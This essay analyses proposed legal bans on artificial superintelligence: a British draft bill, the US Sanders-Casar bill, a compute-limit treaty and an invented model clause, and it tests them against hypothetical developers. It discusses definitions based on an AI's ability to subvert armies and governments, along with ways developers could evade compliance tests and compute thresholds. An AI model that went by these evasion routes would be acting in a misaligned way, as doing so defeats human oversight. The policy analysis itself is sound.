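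Regulators also cannot infer a model's purpose from quantity, as they can with chemicals. Someone holding 500 kilograms of sarin cannot credibly claim to be researching antidotes, because that research needs only grams. The number of copies of a model is not comparable evidence, since one copy is enough to make a million more. The nearest substitute would be to compare a model's abilities with its declared purpose. A weather model has no need to write computer viruses, so a developer whose weather model could write them would have to explain why. This might work for specialised systems, but it would hardly limit a company that declared its purpose as "a general assistant", because almost any ability fits that description.

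The chemicals under the strictest controls, such as the nerve agents in Schedule 1, also have hardly any peaceful uses, so the world gives up little by restricting them. But the most capable AI models are usually the most useful, so a schedule of dangerous models would largely consist of the industry's best products.

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence have another reason to be wary of the general purpose criterion. It permits dangerous things for acceptable purposes, so a medical laboratory may keep a little sarin. They fear that superintelligence would be dangerous whoever built it and for whatever reason. If a statute copied the treaty's exceptions for research and medicine, a laboratory could legally build superintelligence to cure cancer. To stop that laboratory, a ban would have to forbid the aim of building superintelligence, with no exception for what the builder hoped to do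 with it.

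## The bills to ban superintelligence

The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft from the campaign group ControlAI, would ban superintelligence in Britain. Clause 7 rules out the defence that the work was meant to bring "benefits of any kind", so a laboratory could not defend building superintelligence by saying it was meant to cure cancer. ControlAI's page *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg with helping to write the draft. Alex Sobel presented the bill in September 2026. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the definition of superintelligence from the bill Sobel presented, which matches ControlAI's draft except that "capabilities" has become "capability".

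### Defeating the authorities

Under clause 3 of the draft, a system is an artificial superintelligence if it can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This test does not compare the system with human intelligence, so nobody has to decide whether a model that is excellent at mathematics but poor at social tasks counts as superintelligent.

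The verbs differ greatly in strength, though. An ordinary burglar can circumvent the police, but neutralising the army would take something extraordinary. The requirement of serious damage to national security excludes burglars' tools, but it might not exclude a good hacking model. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry in November 2026 forced services offline, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. A prosecutor could argue that a model capable of such an attack renders part of the government ineffective. Clause 3 doesn't require the system to act alone, so it might cover a model that needed help from human hackers.

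Officials could not safely test whether a system can defeat the army, so the draft relies heavily on three kinds of "precursor", which they would specify in regulations.

The first is a resource, which must be measurable and essential to a process that contributes to superintelligence. Ministers would have to list compute, meaning the capacity of AI chips rather than the number of operations in a training run. Designated suppliers would record who uses their chips, how many they use and, if the supplier knows, for what purpose. Suppliers would also have to report any customer they suspected of breaking the ban. But the draft sets no limit on compute, so a company could use as many chips as it liked for a lawful project.

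Precursor skills are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. Ministers would have to list four: breaking into computers, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. The system must be able to do these things "independently", but it still counts as acting independently if a human merely carries out its instructions.

The draft's third category, "accelerants", covers research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely. Automated AI research is the only one that ministers would have to list.

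### What a British prosecutor would have to prove

| Conduct | State of mind | Maximum penalty for an individual |
|---|---|---|
| Activities designed to develop superintelligence, or to facilitate its development | Intention | Life in prison |
| Activities that create a substantial risk of doing so | Recklessness, as the draft defines it | Life in prison |
| Deploying or operating a superintelligent system | Intention | Life in prison |
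| Pursuing automated AI research | Intention | Life in prison |
| Failing to take the precautions that ministers prescribe | None, but a reasonable excuse is a defence | A fine, set by regulations |
| Giving officials false information, or destroying records | Intention to conceal | Two years in prison |

For the offences that carry a life sentence, a company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

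Clause 7 makes the first offence broad by counting activities designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill as facilitating superintelligence. A prosecutor could therefore win a conviction against a company for trying to build a better hacking model without proving that anyone there had thought about superintelligence. This largely avoids the problem of proving an aim that nobody can define. But the draft has no exception for defensive work, so founders would risk life sentences if their start-up trained an AI system to break into clients' networks to help the clients fix the flaws.

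Much would depend on the meaning of "material". Clause 13 defines it as whatever a suitable expert would consider a meaningful increase in the skill, but that definition applies only to clause 13. Judges hearing a case under clause 7 would have to decide whether to use the same definition.

The draft also defines recklessness more broadly than English criminal law usually does. In 2003 the House of Lords held that a reckless person must be aware of the risk, and quashed the convictions of two boys, aged 11 and 12, who had set fire to newspapers behind a shop and caused about £1 million of damage. Under clause 8, a developer is also reckless if it fails to give "due consideration" to a substantial risk when a reasonable person with the same expertise would have done so, which means an executive who never thought about the danger could be guilty. English law does allow life sentences for gross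 negligence manslaughter, but that offence requires a death.

Two presumptions would also help the prosecutor. The court would presume a substantial risk if the work was connected with a material improvement in a precursor skill. It would presume recklessness if the developer broke the prescribed precautions and the breach was connected with the risk, unless there was evidence to the contrary. This approach is considerably harsher on Developer C than a test of purpose. If its assistant unexpectedly became good at hacking, the remaining argument would be about how careful C had been. The draft does tell ministers to create an accident-reporting scheme, so that a developer who had taken the right measures would not be afraid to come forward.

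Individual employees would get less protection. Anyone "partly responsible" for a company's offence would count as having committed it. To avoid liability, an engineer would have to show that they had no intention of taking part, could not reasonably have known, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer who knew what the project was for and kept working on it would fail the second condition, even if they objected in writing every week.

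The offence of automating research applies only if an AI system influences the direction of the research and no human has approved its plans before each important stage. When it defines precursor skills, the draft disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but it doesn't repeat those words for automated research. A laboratory might therefore stay within the law by having an engineer approve the plans with little or no review.

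The bill also contains simple drafting errors. For example, clause 20 sets the fine for ignoring precautions by referring to clause 13(7), which concerns ministers' paperwork, instead of clause 13(9), which contains the offence. Parliament could easily correct this if it debated the bill.

### The government's answer

*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support Sobel's bill, but the government said it was not the right approach. The bill's second reading, its first opportunity for a debate, was due on Friday 13 November. Private members' bills without government support often run out of time on such Fridays. Five days later, the headline of *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) called a different, upcoming debate the Commons' first on the subject, which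 suggests that MPs had not debated Sobel's bill.

The government has become more worried since September. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four "guardrails" that Burnham wants other countries to accept: human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. These are principles for an international agreement at the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. Unlike Sobel's bill, they would let a company build superintelligence if it could show that humans remained in control.

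### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently, pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and then require the department's approval for advanced models. According to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the Senate bill (S. 5493) and the House bill (H.R. 10538) are both in committee.

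The bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless Congress passes them first. Landes reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so the sponsors will have a more receptive Congress if they reintroduce them. The new bills would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. In September he told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence," as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

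Sanders and Casar changed their description of superintelligence between their first summary and the day of introduction. The summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. The release on the day of introduction, reprinted as Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". Both versions also cover a system able to disempower humanity. In the earlier version, this included "undermining" the US government, which a well-run network of fake social media accounts might do.

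### GPT-6 Astra under the definition

The September 3 wording doesn't specify which humans to compare a model with. Compared with an average adult, GPT-6 Astra almost certainly qualifies. It can break out of a browser's sandbox, which very few people can do, and it writes, translates and programs better than most people. Together, these abilities cover a broad range of tasks by any ordinary reading. Compared with the best human in each field, Astra probably doesn't qualify, because its makers and outside testers found hacking challenges it could not solve.

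Changing "match" to "exceeds" and "a broad range" to "most" makes the definition harder to meet, but "most" requires somebody to count domains. Two honest experts could agree about what a model can do but disagree about whether it is superintelligent, because they count differently. Suppose one expert lists ten domains, and the model beats people in four of them: mathematics, programming, translation and medical diagnosis. By that count, it isn't superintelligent. Another expert divides mathematics and programming into five subfields each, and the model beats people in all of those subfields. It now beats people in 12 of 18 domains, so it counts as superintelligent.

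The dispute might never reach a jury, because the bill would also ban systems much weaker than superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which covers any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers.

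Reason argues that this would outlaw the leading laboratories' current models, and notes that the sponsors said in September that AI models "can automate research to build smarter AI". The sponsors' press release doesn't determine the statute's meaning, however, and a defendant could argue that "automate" means doing the whole job. METR judged in the summer that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. But a model could also meet the definition under the separate alternative, "greatly accelerate". Reason reports that in November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research. The hacking trait would be even easier to prove against Astra.

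Supporters may not regard this as a mistake. Casar has said the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and a ban on that has to apply before the process is complete. The word "possess" is harder to defend. Universities and small companies have copies of openly published models on their computers, and they would have to work out whether any of those models had a listed trait.

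Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says that the bill would not automatically ban every existing chatbot. This is correct, because many are too weak to display any of the traits. The article also says that certain company decision-makers, and people outside companies, could face up to 20 years in prison if they violated the law recklessly. A company could lose its authorisation to operate. The recklessness requirement would protect a university librarian with an old model on a hard drive, but not an executive who had read the test results.

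The temporary pause has a simpler trigger. Landes reports that it would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold as the EU's presumption. Developer B's weather model exceeds that threshold, so it would have to wait for the new department unless another part of the definition exempted specialised models.

### What "attempts" adds

Both sponsors' summaries say the penalties apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans. Federal law has no general offence of attempt, so a failed crime is punishable only if a statute covers attempts. Without that wording, a company that tried and failed to build superintelligence might not have broken any rule, at least if its models stayed below the compute limit and showed none of the listed traits.

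An attempt normally requires the purpose of committing the crime and a substantial step towards it, even if success was impossible. A man who buys a bag of sugar from an undercover officer, believing it is cocaine, can be guilty of attempting to possess cocaine. Developer A, which aims to build superintelligence but has few chips, is in much the same position. The Model Penal Code lets a judge reduce or dismiss the charge if an attempt was so unlikely to succeed that it endangered nobody, and A would certainly ask the judge to do so.

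The word "attempts" adds an intent-based offence to a law that otherwise depends mostly on what a system can do. A developer that recklessly produced a forbidden system would be guilty, but one that was equally reckless and failed to produce it would not, because an attempt normally requires intent.

The word "circumvent" probably covers Developer D. If D split a training run to stay under 10²⁵ operations, a prosecutor could rely on the purpose of the split, as in cases of structured cash deposits.

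### Hernández and TsviBT

Neither bill follows the advice of the lawyer Katalina Hernández, in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, to use strict liability and clearly defined precursors. She replies there to TsviBT, who had asked whether fuzzy definitions are really a problem, since the law often uses them. But both bills avoid her objection that a ban defined by its outcome comes too late, because they don't wait for a catastrophe.

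The disagreement is over how companies respond to vague wording. Suppose a company would gain $1 billion by taking one more step towards a forbidden system, and the fine is $3 billion. Under a vague law, the company thinks there is a one in five chance that a court would find the step illegal. Its expected fine is $600 million, so it goes ahead. Under a law that clearly forbids the step, it expects to be fined the full $3 billion, so it stops. This supports Hernández. But a clear law also sets no fine for steps just short of the line, and companies will take all of them, as Nvidia did when it designed chips to fit the export rules.

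An executive who would accept a one-in-five chance of a corporate fine may not accept the same chance of 20 years in prison. A vague criminal law can therefore keep people further from the danger than a clear one, which supporters of a ban might welcome. Courts would view this less favorably, because the requirement of fair notice exists to stop legislatures from using vague laws to frighten people away from lawful conduct.

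Her case for strict liability relies on precedents that don't quite support it. One is nuclear law's supposed limit of 8 kilograms of plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses that figure, roughly the amount that could make a bomb, to plan inspections, not to cap how much a country may own. Japan lawfully owns more than 40 tonnes, though the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids it to make or acquire a nuclear weapon. Limits on the size of nuclear tests are a better example, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground explosions at 150 kilotons.

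She also cites European product liability, European data protection and American export controls. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful, but it pays compensation. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a company can be fined under the data protection rules only if it broke them intentionally or negligently. An American exporter can owe a civil penalty without being at fault, but can be imprisoned only for a wilful violation. Strict liability is common where the penalty is money, but her examples give little support for using it to imprison people.

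The main objection in the comments, some of which appear in *Most “AGI ban” proposals define AGI by outcome*, is that a list of precursors misses new routes, as with the assault-weapons ban. Hernández could answer that regulators can update the list, as ministers could under the British draft. But regulators would learn of a new route only after somebody had found it, and that person would have good reason to keep it secret.

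A reply to *What could a policy banning AGI look like* distinguishes a policy that makes AGI research illegal from one that stops everyone, including intelligence agencies, from doing it. American export controls once made it illegal to export strong encryption, but the software spread abroad anyway. In 1995 supporters of the encryption program PGP published its source code as a book, because the rules were much weaker for printed pages. Sobel's bill would bind the Crown, including Britain's intelligence agencies. It would not cover work carried out wholly abroad, so both bills direct their governments to seek an international agreement.

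### A treaty with a low limit

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published a proposal for such an agreement in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Work done on a model after its main training would have a separate limit of 10²³ operations. The signatories, led by the United States and China, would track AI chips to check that everyone complied.

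This comes closest to what Hernández wants. Nobody would have to define superintelligence in court, because the limit is far below anything people now call superintelligence. Llama 3.1, released in 2024, was trained with about 38 times as much computation as the limit allows. One hundred A100 chips running at full speed would take about a year to reach the limit.

A low compute limit would forbid most of the industry's new models, including harmless ones, and Developer B would have to do its weather forecasting with about 0.5 per cent of the compute it planned to use. The limit would also not stay effective indefinitely, because methods would keep improving. The proposal would therefore also prohibit research that would advance AI towards superintelligence, which again raises the question of what counts as such research.

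### Banning the pursuit of something that doesn't exist

Another proposal is to outlaw the pursuit of superintelligence rather than the finished system, which is roughly what the first offence in the British draft does. One objection is that nobody can define superintelligence, or that the law would criminalise the pursuit of something that doesn't exist and may never exist.

Legislatures have previously banned things that did not yet exist. Britain outlawed human reproductive cloning in 2001, when nobody had cloned a person. The Act was only a few lines long because Parliament could name the forbidden step, placing in a woman an embryo created by means other than fertilisation. In 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, before any army had used them in war. That ban depends on the designer's purpose, but the harm it refers to, blindness,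 is well understood.

The lack of a definition of superintelligence is therefore a much stronger objection to the bills than the fact that it doesn't exist yet. Creating superintelligence has no equivalent of the embryo transfer, a single necessary act that everyone could recognise. Training is the nearest candidate, but companies also train models for unrelated purposes, such as predicting rain.

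### A draft clause for the four developers

A clause could forbid the pursuit and add a precursor that somebody can test. This one, like its figures, is invented:

> (1) No one may train or modify an AI system for the purpose of creating artificial superintelligence.
>
> (2) Anyone who trains a system with more than 10²⁵ operations, counting all earlier versions and any work done by others under an arrangement with them, must let the Institute test it after each tenth of the training.
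>
> (3) No one may continue to train a system, or let others use it, once they know that it has passed the precursor test.

"Artificial superintelligence" would mean a system that, without human direction, can do nearly all paid intellectual work better than the experts who do it now. The precursor test would consist of 40 unpublished problems in AI research, each taking a skilled researcher about a week. A system would pass if it solved 20 of them on the first attempt. Breaking (1) or (3) could lead to prison, and breaking (2) could lead to a fine.

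| Developer | British draft | American bill, as described by its sponsors and the press | Illustrative clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Guilty, if it aims at a system that could defeat the authorities | Guilty of an attempt, if it has taken a substantial step | Guilty under (1) |
| B | Lawful, though its chip supplier may have to record the purchase | Paused, unless specialised models are exempt | Lawful, after tests that it will fail |
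| C | Guilty, if a listed skill improved and C was careless enough | Guilty, if it recklessly developed or kept a model with a listed trait | Guilty under (3), but only if it carries on after the model passes |
| D | The split makes no difference, because there is no compute limit | Guilty, if it split the training to avoid the pause | Must have the combined model tested |

The clause treats B sensibly. A weather model can't read the test questions, so the Institute would quickly clear it. The clause is also fairer to C than either bill, because C commits no crime until someone has told it what its model can do.

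C may also avoid the ban when it shouldn't. If the assistant is excellent at attacking power grids but mediocre at AI research, it never passes the test, and C can sell it. The drafters could add tests for hacking and weapons, as both bills in effect do, but each new test would extend the ban to more products that are useful. C could also avoid the ban by stopping development once the assistant solves 19 of the 40 problems.

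D can no longer use partner companies to evade regulation, since the clause counts their operations. But it could still separately train four specialist models that each solve ten of the problems and together might solve all 40. The Institute would have to test the models together, which it would think of doing only if it knew that D planned to use them that way.

The developer most likely to escape enforcement entirely is one that isn't on the list. It seeks superintelligence without saying so, and its method is efficient enough to keep the training run below 10²⁵ operations, so the Institute will never see the model. Subsection (1) forbids this work, but an investigator would need an informant to discover it.

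The bills would cover some people they probably shouldn't. A two-person start-up that believes it can build superintelligence on a few rented chips would commit a serious crime under (1), however hopeless its plan. A university whose AI research assistant solved 20 problems would have to withdraw it from a hospital using it to design drug trials, even if it was nowhere near superintelligence. The drafters could let the Institute license such systems one at a time. They would then need a second limit, somewhere between a very good research assistant and superintelligence, above which the Institute could not license any system.
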